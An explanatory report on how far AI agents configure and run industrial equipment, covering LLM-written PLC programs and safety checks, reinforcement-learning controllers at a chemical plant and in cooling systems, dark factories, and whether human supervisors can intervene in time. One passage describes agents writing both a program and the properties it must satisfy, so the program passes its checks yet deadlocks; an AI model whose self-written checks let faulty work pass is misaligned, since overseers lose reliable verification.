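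GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, which involve a single function, and 84% of the medium ones, which combine several functions in one job, but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately, because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. In the hard cases that ran, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule 65% of the time when controlling motion and 32% when handling materials.

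Our example of two conveyors feeding one robot is one of the hard cases, because it involves independent jobs that share equipment. The models in this test had one attempt and could not try out their programs. Letting GPT-5.5 check and revise its work, using four published methods, did not consistently improve its results. Newer models will probably do better, perhaps much better, so these percentages may soon be out of date.

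Better models would still need a specification of the task. For each task, Kim and colleagues specified what every signal means, how each device responds, the starting state, the permitted operating conditions and the safety rules. These specifications were difficult to get right, even for specialists. Kim and colleagues revised 18 of the 100 after four practitioners had reviewed them. An engineer who hands the programming to an agent has to write a similar specification or check one that an agent has drafted.

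### Setting parameters

Some parameters follow directly from the descriptions. Suppose the new conveyor has to deliver 20 boxes a minute, each 0.4 metres long, with gaps of 0.2 metres so that the robot can grip them. The belt speed must be at least

$$v = \frac{20 \times (0.4 + 0.2)}{60} = 0.2 \text{ m/s}$$

The conveyor's description gives a maximum of 0.5 m/s, so the software may choose any speed between the minimum and that limit. No engineer has to enter a value, and if the production rate changes, the software can repeat the calculation.

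But tall boxes may tip over at 0.5 m/s when they cross from one belt to another. This limit depends on the boxes as well as the belt, so the conveyor's manufacturer could not have put it in the description. Either a person has to know the limit, or the system has to determine it by experiment, preferably in a simulator.

Xia tried such experiments on a simulated mixing container. One agent observed the mixture, another suggested why it was uneven, and a third changed the order of the ingredients or the strength of the mixing. The agents could run the whole cycle by themselves, but Xia evaluated the results only qualitatively and gave no success rate. Xia also warns that if the simulator leaves out something important, the agents may choose settings that look plausible but are physically invalid. For example, in a conveyor simulator that doesn't model tipping, tests at 0.5 m/s would always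 succeed, even if real boxes would tip over at that speed.

### Safety checks and release

Software is good at checking whether a system follows rules that people have written. It can test whether the new conveyor stops when the robot stops, and repeat the test in a thousand simulated situations that no engineer would have time to set up. Some tools also use model checking, which examines every state a program can reach and looks for any that break a rule. *SemaPLC* (2026) notes that this kind of verification checks only the specified properties, and only within the program model the tool supports.

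Agents can write the rules as well, but then a single misunderstanding may affect both the program and the test. Kim and colleagues found an example in Agents4PLC, a published method in which agents write a program and the properties it must satisfy. The program was supposed to hand a workpiece to a receiving station, but it waited for the station to confirm receipt before letting go, and the station could confirm only afterward. The generated properties contained the same mistake, so the program passed its checks and then waited forever.

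A deadlock like this is harmless, but the new conveyor also creates hazards that no device's description mentions, because they come from the layout. A worker's hand could get caught where the two belts run close together, and the robot now reaches into a space where people used to walk. A camera like the one in Liu and colleagues' cell could measure the distance between the belts, but somebody still has to recognise that the distance matters and decide how much risk is acceptable.

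Release is the decision that the line may now run. Software can make this decision in a limited sense, by withholding a program until it passes every check. SemaPLC has a gate that does this, and Chen and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the system with GPT-4o as the model. The reconstructed gate accepted 75 programs, six of which were faulty, and rejected 42 correct ones. An error rate of 8% among accepted programs might be tolerable if an engineer reviews them afterwards, but not if the gate is the last check before a robot moves.

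Köhle and colleagues suggest that real factories have agents generate a production program and verify it in simulation, then have an engineer review and approve it before it runs on physical equipment. The agents would no longer be able to improvise around a failed belt unless the engineer had also approved some improvisation in advance.

### How much of this does industry use?

*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2022) surveyed people who build and maintain software about systems that use feedback loops to adapt themselves, and received 184 valid responses from 21 countries. *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2022) covers an earlier batch of 113 responses, in which 62 people (55%) had worked with concrete self-adaptive systems.

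The survey does not show that about half of industry uses self-configuration. The researchers invited people through their own networks, which probably favoured those interested in the subject. Self-adaptation also includes repair, optimisation and protection, and the survey covered software of all kinds. A typical example is a cloud service that adds servers when demand rises. This is self-configuration, but the servers are nearly identical, and adding one does not put anyone at risk of physical injury.

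In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026; Xia is a co-author) reviewed 88 publications on language-model agents in industry. They rated each system on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to proven operation. Three quarters were at levels 4 to 6, the range for prototypes and early validation. Only eight publications (9%) had evidence oriented towards deployment. Companies don't always publish what they deploy, so the true share may be higher.

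Henkel and colleagues also compared these agents with older, rule-based ones. The share that could interact with people was 37 percentage points higher among the new agents, and the share that could deal with uncertainty was 35 points higher. But the share that could negotiate with other agents was 39 points lower. Older agent systems often used negotiation to assign jobs to machines without a central planner. Most of the new agents assist people instead, which suggests that their designers expect an engineer to be present.

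### The argument for self-configuration

Supporters of the term can point to choices that no engineer made. In Köhle and colleagues' factory, nobody had specified how the coordinator should respond to a belt that reports success but doesn't move. In Xia's laboratory, the users' tasks had no stored procedures, so the agents composed a sequence for each one while the system was running. Both systems changed how their parts work together, which goes further than adjusting a gain.

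People also have to supply less than they used to. Ten years ago, an engineer would have typed in the conveyor's description, connected its data and written its program. Agents can now draft all three. The objection that people wrote the description no longer applies when an agent wrote it from a manual.

It also seems unfair to require the system to start from nothing. An engineer who configures a production line chooses from catalogues, follows standards other people wrote, and may need a manager's signature, but we still say the engineer configured it. Limited options and outside approval therefore shouldn't by themselves disqualify a machine.

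### The argument against it

Opponents reply that the system only selects from possibilities that people built into it. Köhle and colleagues' agents had instructions describing the modules, the routes and the rules for handling a plate after inspection. A separate program removed physically impossible commands from the list before the agents saw it. The command for moving a plate already had a setting for direction, so to make the detour the agents only had to change "clockwise" to "counter-clockwise" and repeat the command.

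The agents also depended on a program that tracked the state of the factory and added it to every request. Without this information, the single agent succeeded with the failed belt in two runs out of ten, down from four. A simulation can provide the position of every plate without sensors, but a real factory would need them along the belt, and an engineer would have to decide where to put them before anyone knew which stretch would fail.

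A system that selects only from what people built may still configure itself. A chess program chooses only among legal moves, yet people don't credit its moves to whoever invented the rules. Self-configuration depends on how many possibilities there are and whether the designers had already worked out which one to use in each situation. The calculation of belt speed is therefore weak evidence of self-configuration, because the formula gives the answer. Xia's task sequences are better evidence, because the designers had listed the functions but not the ways of combining them.

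The comparison with the engineer also has a weakness. An engineer can notice that the catalogue lacks a suitable part and order one from elsewhere, or ask whether the line needs a second conveyor at all. The agents in these tests worked with the tools they had. Xia gives "optimize factory efficiency" as an example of a task that fails because it is too abstract to break into steps. A current model could ask what the user meant or propose several plans. But somebody would then have to choose a plan, and choosing between higher output and lower energy use, for example, comes close to setting the system's final goal.

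The need for release is a strong objection to calling the whole process self-configuration, but a weak objection to using the term for any single step. If an agent connects the conveyor's data and an engineer approves the result, the agent still made the connection, and the engineer only decided that the factory may rely on it.

### Dividing up the conveyor

The table applies both arguments to the new conveyor. It assumes favourable conditions: the conveyor is a known type, the description is accurate, and the agent has access to the line's control software.

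| Step | What the system can claim | What people can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the conveyor | Detects it on the network or by camera | Gave it an identity; chose the protocol; labelled the training images |
| Read its description | Reads the standard entries, or drafts them from a manual | Wrote the manual and the dictionary; correct the draft |
| Match its functions to the task | Chooses and orders the functions; drafts code for sharing the robot | Decided that the robot should serve both lines; specified the signals and rules |
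| Set its parameters | Calculates a belt speed and updates it when production changes | Set the production rate; know that tall boxes tip over |
| Check safety | Tests the written rules in many simulated situations | Identify hazards in the layout; decide which risks are acceptable |
| Release it for use | Blocks programs that fail a check | Give permission to run, and answer for it |

The case for self-configuration is strongest in the first two steps and in calculating the belt speed. There, the system can do work that an engineer would otherwise do for each new conveyor, and most of the human work can be reused. For example, once someone has labeled the images for one type of conveyor, later conveyors of that type need no more labels.

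An agent can do part of the matching. It can put existing functions in order and, on current evidence, can usually write code for a simple job. But GPT-5.5 failed three times out of four at jobs like sharing the robot, so an engineer would still have to test the program thoroughly and perhaps rewrite it. Better models could change the verdict on matching sooner than on the other steps.

Opponents have the stronger argument on safety and release. More capable models could help with safety, for instance by examining the layout and listing hazards that an engineer had overlooked. But the company can decide who approves a release, regardless of what the agent can do. It could let the agent release changes to the belt speed between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s without asking, and require an engineer's approval for anything that alters the robot's movements. The agent would then configure part of the line from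 start to finish, within limits set by someone else.

If a factory added an unfamiliar type of conveyor, Liu and colleagues' system would prompt a person to identify it and store the answer. The person would do part of the discovery and description that first time, but the system could handle an identical conveyor alone. How far a system configures itself therefore depends partly on how often the factory buys new types of equipment.

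## What do people still do where AI runs a plant or factory?

The fullest public account of the human work around an AI controller comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a controller trained by reinforcement learning has moved two valves on a distillation column since 2022. Google has described how AI took over cooling its data centres, Honeywell is promoting an AI control room in Abu Dhabi, and several manufacturers run factories with the lights off. In most of these places, people have handed over repetitive work but still configure and watch the systems. The owners rarely say how many people that takes.

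### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. It makes butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. The column heats a mixture of hydrocarbons to separate out the butadiene, which is difficult because the hydrocarbons boil at similar temperatures. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level, or the quality of the product suffers. The company also wants to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. A sudden change in the weather can disrupt both the liquid level and the use of waste heat.

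In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from the AI's supplier, Yokogawa, plant staff recall that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control. Operators therefore set both valves by hand. They did so about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article about a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

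Sakura's team picked this column because people had to intervene in it so often. They did not want to replace PID loops or advanced process control where they already worked. The choice was sensible, but it makes the column atypical, because much of the process was already highly automated and an AI there would have had few interventions to remove.

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Engineers first built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the algorithm, called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (Yokogawa, 2022). When Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning.

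A much simplified reward for this column shows why. Let $L$ be the liquid level and $L^*$ its target, both in per cent, and let $S$ be the steam used, in tonnes an hour:

$$r = -\,|L - L^*| - \lambda S$$

Before the controller learns how to work the valves, a person chooses $\lambda$, the number that sets how much stability the company will give up to save energy. If $\lambda$ is 2, saving a tonne of steam an hour justifies letting the level drift by up to 2 percentage points. If it is 0.5, the same saving justifies a drift of only half a point.

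After the training, engineers checked the model against past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain the model's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training it. For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS.

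The AI directly controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product that failed its specification. According to Yokogawa's summary of the test, only monitoring was needed and "basically, no human intervention was required".

Nobody took over from the AI during the 35 days, but operators called a member of the plant's staff several times to ask if they could stop it. They were nervous because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The run continued, so he presumably told them to leave it on. A count of interventions would leave out these calls, which show that people were still deciding whether the AI should carry on.

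### What the AI saved

Operators making one round of adjustments every 15 minutes would have made 3,360 rounds during those 35 days (840 hours). The companies had worked on the project for 18 months by the end of the run.

They don't report how long a round took. If it took two minutes, the AI saved 112 hours of work in the 35 days, hardly enough to justify the effort. Over a year it would save about 35,000 rounds and 1,170 hours, or roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. The interruptions may have mattered more than the hours, since an operator who has to return to the same valves every 15 minutes can't concentrate on anything else for long.

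The six months of review probably added to the operators' work. At the same pace, they would have gone through some 17,500 rounds, checking a recommendation as well as entering values in each. That is about five times as many rounds as the AI then removed in its first 35 days.

The most striking benefit is a 40% reduction in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this is 40% of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not of the whole plant's steam. For example, if maintaining the level took 10 of every 100 tonnes of steam that a plant used, the saving would be 4 tonnes.

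The figure comes from the companies, which give no tonnages and compare the AI with an earlier period rather than with operators working under the same conditions. Changes in weather or feedstock could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it, because the test lasted about a year and outside temperatures varied by about 40°C during that time.

Control Global reports that by 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, with no problems caused by the model. Yokogawa modified the model after the first run, using data and analysis from ENEOS, and the new version started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Yet the 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. Both can be true if the old model would still have worked and the engineers had a better one, but the year of stable control included human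 work on the controller.

In the customer story, staff describe a model that keeps the level within 5% of its target, and a new one in development that they hope will keep it within about 2%. They expect the new model to reduce the operators' workload further, so the operators evidently still had some work to do.

### What people kept

People at ENEOS and Yokogawa chose the column, built the simulator, wrote the reward and set rule-based limits on the AI's actions. The DCS alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators monitor the column and can stop the AI, and engineers refine the model. In the 2022 trial, JSR assessed the AI's safety, while Yokogawa built and maintained it. Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

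Stopping the AI returns the column to what staff call normal DCS operation. Somebody then has to adjust these two valves by hand every 15 minutes, because conventional control never managed them well enough to do without people. The company therefore still needs operators who know how to make these adjustments, although on an ordinary day none of them has to.

### Google's cooling, from advice to control

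Google's data centres went through a similar change from advice to direct control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a 2016 system that recommended ways to save energy. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out. They learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but complained that it took too much effort and supervision. An AI that only advises can leave people with more work than before, and here the operators themselves asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

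By 2018, the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict which combination of actions will use the least energy within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions before carrying them out. The AI makes up to 288 rounds of decisions a day, three times as many as the Yokkaichi operators had made by hand.

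Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, and two separate systems check the rest. Other software monitors the connection between the cloud and the building and checks for violations of the safety limits. If it finds one, it switches gradually to a neutral state to avoid jolting the equipment. The older rule-based controller remains available as a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

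Only the override needs a person at the moment something goes wrong. The other seven work by themselves, but only if people have set them up properly, and operators wrote the list of limits that the AI must respect. Unlike in Yokkaichi, existing rules can run the cooling if the AI stops, so nobody has to start adjusting equipment every few minutes.

Cooling efficiency had improved by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators left AI mode or how many people supervised it, so their figures are much better evidence of energy savings than of labour savings.

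### The same idea in two ordinary buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the work behind such a system much more fully. In this later trial, DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane adapted the method to two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The AI chose setpoints and switched equipment on and off, while conventional controllers below it did the rest. Every five minutes, it considered up to 100,000 combinations of actions. Several neural networks predicted the effect of each one, and the AI kept an action $a$ only if

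$$\mu(a) + \alpha\,\sigma(a) \le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted value of a quantity with a limit, such as a water temperature, and $u$ is the limit. The term $\sigma$ measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the AI should be about those differences.

Suppose the water may not get warmer than 8°C, and $\alpha$ is 1. If the networks predict 7.6°C for an action and differ by 0.3, the total is 7.9 and the action stays on the list. The AI rejects an action for which they predict 7.7°C but differ by 0.5, because the total is 8.2, even if that action would use less energy. Of the remaining actions, it normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. It occasionally tries an action with a less certain outcome in order to learn.

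People set 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the readings that could result. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write out every rule beforehand. Some of the rules conflicted, and at times the AI had no permitted action left. In other cases, engineers found that the new rules prohibited useful things the old controller was doing. The engineers worked with Trane to relax the rules.

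Engineers also had to deal with stuck sensors, missing data and readings in the wrong units. They wrote a separate rule for how many chillers (the machines that cool the water) to run, because the effects of that decision lasted too long for the model to learn easily. The software retrained the model daily on new data. Before deploying a new version, engineers tested whether its predictions agreed with a few dozen relationships that specialists expected, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy.

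Even after routine maintenance, the AI model's older data no longer described the equipment correctly. Cleaning a heat exchanger makes a chiller more efficient overnight, and recalibrating a sensor shifts all its readings.

The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, leaving out the two hours after each switch. This is a fairer comparison than a before-and-after one. The AI used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but they were measured against a rule-based controller that engineers had tuned before the trial.

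According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI returns control to the rule-based controller if no available action is safe. The survey counts the trial as reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data centres, because it requires a public primary source to confirm the method. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one by describing their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

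They concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would work without major changes, and that wider use would require much less engineering at each site.

### Honeywell's control room in Abu Dhabi

The AIs at the Yokkaichi column and the cooling plants each had one well-defined job. Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge are trying to use AI more broadly at Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) announced a trial in June 2025, with the aim of creating the industry's first "AI-driven control room designed for full-scale, real-time operation".

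Borouge declared the trial complete in January 2026. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) lists three possible gains: efficiency up by as much as 20%, downtime down by 20%, and operating costs down by up to 15%. Borouge wrote that the results "indicate the potential" for these gains, but did not report that the plant had achieved them, or over how many hours or on which equipment.

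In June 2026, Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, the product used in the trial, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter (Honeywell, 2026). The head of Honeywell's process automation business said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". In the same announcement, Honeywell calls the work at Ruwais a proof of concept and says that Borouge will "further demonstrate the potential" and assess whether to extend the work.

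The only measured result in that announcement is that the platform predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in "multiple pilots". Industry EMEA's *AI Assistant Predicts Industrial Alarms Before Occurrence* attributes the same figure to pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, so it probably doesn't come from Borouge. The predictions were made by Operations Assistant, a feature that helps operators make decisions. They give operators more time to respond, but they don't show that the AI could respond without them.

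An average lead time also doesn't show how many alarms the software missed. A tool that predicts one alarm in ten and a tool that predicts nine in ten could both average seven minutes of warning. An operator would also want to know how many predicted alarms never occurred.

Honeywell describes agents that act on the operator's behalf when something abnormal happens, but it doesn't report what share of the actions were automatic rather than recommended. It expects the software to increase each operator's "scope of responsibilities" and to help less experienced operators run a plant as a veteran would, but it doesn't promise to eliminate operators. If each operator could look after one and a half times as much equipment, for example, four could do the work of six, which would save a lot of labour but still leave four people supervising.

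The two valves in Yokkaichi are currently better evidence of what AI can do without people than the whole control room in Ruwais, because ENEOS has reported hours of operation, takeovers and years of use. Nobody outside the companies has checked these reports, however.

### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" or "dark" factory keeps producing with nobody on the floor. The idea goes back to the 1980s, as Singh (2026) explains in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, and doesn't require AI.

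In Shenyang, in north-eastern China, a state-owned company runs a plant that makes large parts for machine tools. Zou (2026), in *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, describes more than ten huge machining centres there that run around the clock. Carts on rails bring the workpieces, which are then cleaned, stored and inspected with little manual work.

A night-shift inspector watches machine temperatures, spindles and workpiece positions on a screen in a monitoring room at the side of the hall. Before the change, one person could look after only one or two machines and had to load them by hand. More than ten machines would therefore have needed at least six people per shift. Zou mentions one inspector but does not give the total staff, so it is unclear how many jobs have gone. A manager says production efficiency has risen by 50%.

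It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), another Xinhua report, describes AI at the Shenyang plant that spots open flames and people smoking. This monitoring is useful for safety but does not control the machining, and the need to detect smoking suggests that people are sometimes in the building.

Wu and Hong also visited an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean the equipment around two large ball mills, which grind the ore. Staff control the whole process from a centre 2 km away. This is remote operation, so the control room could be full of staff even if the production hall is dark and empty.

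A concrete-testing laboratory on a motorway project in Zhejiang province comes closer to running unattended. *混凝土检测有了“黑灯工厂”* (Sun, 2026) reports that it operates 24 hours a day and can test more than 200 sets of samples. A technician orders a sample, and a container on an overhead rail collects the concrete. A robot fills the moulds and smooths the surface, and a driverless vehicle takes the blocks to a chamber where they harden. Software tracks their age and sends them for testing on time.

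People still enter the batch, the time of casting and the intended strength of each block. Managers monitor remotely and adjust the parameters when the software warns them about a quality problem or an equipment fault.

### How long can a factory run alone?

The most quoted figure for how long the Japanese robot maker FANUC can run its factory unattended is 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* gives it as "one estimate", along with an output of 50 robots every 24 hours. FANUC itself more cautiously describes unmanned machining "for long hours, including nights and weekends". A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours, far short of the 720 hours in 30 days.

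FANUC's description also covers only the machining of parts. In other factories on its sites, workers and robots assemble heavy parts together. Machining is better suited than assembly to running unattended, because a robot can repeatedly load similar pieces of metal into a machine. Industrial Automation India repeats the 30-day figure but adds that people remain essential at FANUC for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision.

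A few people still do supervision and maintenance at Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, which reports that Xiaomi gives an automation figure of 81% for the whole production line. New Atlas reported that no humans worked on the production lines, and quoted the company's founder as saying that "100% of the key processes" were automated. Both percentages can be correct, because the 81% figure also covers processes that Xiaomi doesn't consider key.

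SlashGear also calls the company's claim of one phone per second an exaggeration. The factory makes 10 million phones a year, which is about one every three seconds if it runs nonstop.

### Maintenance, changeovers and exceptions

Singh finds that the convincing cases of unattended production involve large volumes and little variety. A cell that makes the same part for weeks can run unattended through a night shift if it has robots to load it, sensors to measure the parts and software to detect worn tools. Siemens, which sells factory software, also considers unattended production easiest for "simple mass production of a standard product on a fixed schedule".

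This is partly because changeovers need an engineer, and short runs mean more changeovers. Suppose each changeover takes an engineer four hours. A cell that runs for three weeks between changeovers needs the engineer less than 1% of the time. A small workshop that changes parts after every 12 hours of production needs one for 4 hours out of every 16, or 25% of the time. Even if the robots were identical, only the first cell could run unattended for long. Singh adds that workshops with short runs rarely recover the cost of the extra sensors and inspection equipment.

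An AI that wrote the new program could shorten the changeover, but a person might still have to fit different grippers or clamps, unless the cell had a robot to do it.

Maintenance is harder at night, because a machine that breaks down at 2 a.m. may stand idle until morning. Companies hope to use digital twins to predict failures and schedule repairs in advance. But Singh cites interviews with maintenance staff showing that many of these efforts had not got beyond pilots or narrow uses. Many of the supposed twins only display data and cannot act on the equipment, so they need "somebody awake in the building" to read them, a job much like the night inspector's in Shenyang.

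Xiaomi goes further and says its system can diagnose and fix problems by itself. The system may well correct a misaligned part or restart a stalled machine, but the company keeps people for maintenance, so the claim can't extend to every repair. Siemens describes a more modest arrangement, in which people oversee production remotely and get an alert when they need to act. This works only if somebody is free to respond and the fault can wait until they arrive.

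Unexpected variation causes trouble even when nothing has broken. Singh gives the example of a fixture, the device that holds a part in place, slowly drifting out of tolerance. The robots can keep working normally while the parts get worse. An inspection sensor may catch the drift, but a person usually has to find the cause and decide what to do with the parts already made.

### The cases compared

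The table lists the human work in each case. "Not reported" marks details that the companies and journalists leave out. It appears most often under intervention and maintenance, where figures would best support a claim of autonomy.

| Case | Configuration | Supervision | Intervention | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS distillation column | People chose the column, built the simulator, wrote the reward, set the limits and reviewed the AI for six months | Operators monitor the column | No takeover in the first 840 hours; later number not reported; operators can stop the AI | Plant shutdowns for repairs; engineers refine the model |
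| Google data centres | Operators defined the safety limits; engineers built the models and safeguards | Operators supervise | Operators can leave AI mode at any time; number not reported | Not reported |
| Two commercial buildings | Engineers and facility managers drew up 83 limits; specialists helped to write the tests | Engineers monitored the AI and compared its decisions with the old controller's | People relaxed conflicting limits and corrected faulty data | Cleaning of heat exchangers and recalibration of sensors, which also changed the AI's data |
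| Borouge control room | Not reported in detail | Operators remain, with wider responsibilities | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shenyang machine-tool plant | Not reported | An inspector watches the screens at night | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ansteel ore plant | Not reported | Staff 2 km away | Staff control the process remotely | Robots inspect and clean; repairs not reported |
| Zhejiang concrete laboratory | Staff enter the details of each block | Managers watch remotely | Technicians start the sampling; managers adjust parameters after warnings | Not reported |
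| FANUC machining | People program the system | People supervise the robots | Not reported | People do preventive maintenance |
| Xiaomi phone factory | Not reported | A few people | Not reported; Xiaomi says the system fixes problems itself | A few people |

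## Can human supervisors step in when they are needed?

Operators in Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres are allowed to stop the AI at any time, but this protects the plant only if they can work out what is wrong before the damage is done. An operator who needs ten minutes to find the fault can save a large tank with a slow leak, but not a small one that empties in five.

### In the loop and on the loop

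Most of these sites use some form of supervisory control. A computer runs the control loop, and a person gives it occasional instructions, monitors its reports and can take over.

In the strict sense, a person is *in the loop* if every action waits for their approval, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts without waiting, but they watch it and can stop it, as at level 7. Level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto an action, falls between the two.

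The two arrangements fail in opposite ways when the operator isn't paying attention. Suppose the AI calculates that the tank's setpoint should rise to 68% before the boiler's morning peak. With an operator in the loop, the level stays at 50% until somebody approves the change, and the boiler may run short of water. With an operator on the loop, the level starts rising at once, even if 68% is a mistake.

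*Design, Implementation and Evaluation of an Immersive Teleoperation Interface* describes a simple test of on-the-loop supervision. Participants supervised a simulated robot as it followed a set route through a warehouse. In some runs, the robot would hit an obstacle on the route unless the participant took control.

Approving every action takes a lot of work, as Google's operators complained, and it can make results worse even though it seems safer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study in which people performed worse when they had a computer to help them. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's decisions added to their workload.

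### A time budget

Supervision on the loop can prevent harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The clock starts when the fault occurs, and the time to act includes the time the action takes to have an effect.

Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks shut when the water level is 50%, and the boiler lowers the level by 2 percentage points a minute. The tank will be empty in 25 minutes. The low-level alarm sounds at 20%, which is 15 minutes after the fault. If the operator takes 1 minute to see the alarm, 5 to find the cause and 2 to open a bypass, water flows again 23 minutes after the fault, 2 minutes before the tank would have been empty.

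Suppose a smaller tank loses 5 points a minute. The alarm sounds after 6 minutes, and the tank is empty after 10. The same operator again takes 8 minutes to respond, so the water is restored after 14 minutes, 4 minutes too late. The operator has the power to intervene in both cases but can do so in time only with the first tank.

Researchers can measure parts of this budget. For *ATIM* (2026), a model that predicts how long operators' actions take, researchers recorded participants' mouse movements and response times in a simulated nuclear control room. The participants read printed procedures, found the matching values on a screen and compared them. They already had the right procedure, so these measurements leave out the time needed to notice a fault and find its cause, which took 21 of the 23 minutes in the example of the larger tank.

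### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why operators of automated plants may need a long time to understand a fault. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore get the hardest cases without the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may have become a beginner again. Skilled operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing around the target. The monitoring operator also takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. If the level then starts to swing, it is hard to tell whether the fault or the operator's corrections are causing it.

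Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. If understanding the fault took 15 minutes instead of 5, water would return to the larger tank after 33 minutes, but the tank would have run dry after 25.

Supervisors can't simply watch more carefully. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

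Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides faster or better than people do, so the operator can only check whether a decision looks acceptable. The ENEOS operators who asked to stop the AI could not tell whether a valve movement they had never thought of was an error or an improvement.

Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on skills their operators had learned by running the plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would lack these skills. The Yokkaichi column may be reaching this point, since an operator hired there in 2024 may never have had to adjust the two valves every 15 minutes.

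Bainbridge's paper argues from examples and earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how large these effects are. Her argument also doesn't apply equally to every plant. As she acknowledged, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The problem is worst where the automation rarely fails.

### Experiments on awareness and takeover

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then had the system fail. People took longer to make decisions after the failure, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working on the problem to passively following the system.

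Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the more general claim that more automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails, much as a taller tree has further to fall. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, co-written by three of them, of the 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning had criticised for relying heavily on students.

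For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by how much was automated and by how well people did, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, from +1 (more automation always went with better results) to −1 (always with worse ones). The correlation averaged +0.51 for performance while the automation worked (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after people had to take over (nine experiments, five of which found a decline). For situation awareness, it averaged −0.29.

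The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared systems before and after this step, the correlation between automation and performance after a takeover was −0.90. However, only two of the six appear to have measured takeovers, so the exact figure is unreliable. The negative correlation is consistent with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who no longer chooses the actions has less reason to think about the process. A plant takes this step when its AI starts changing setpoints itself instead of recommending them.

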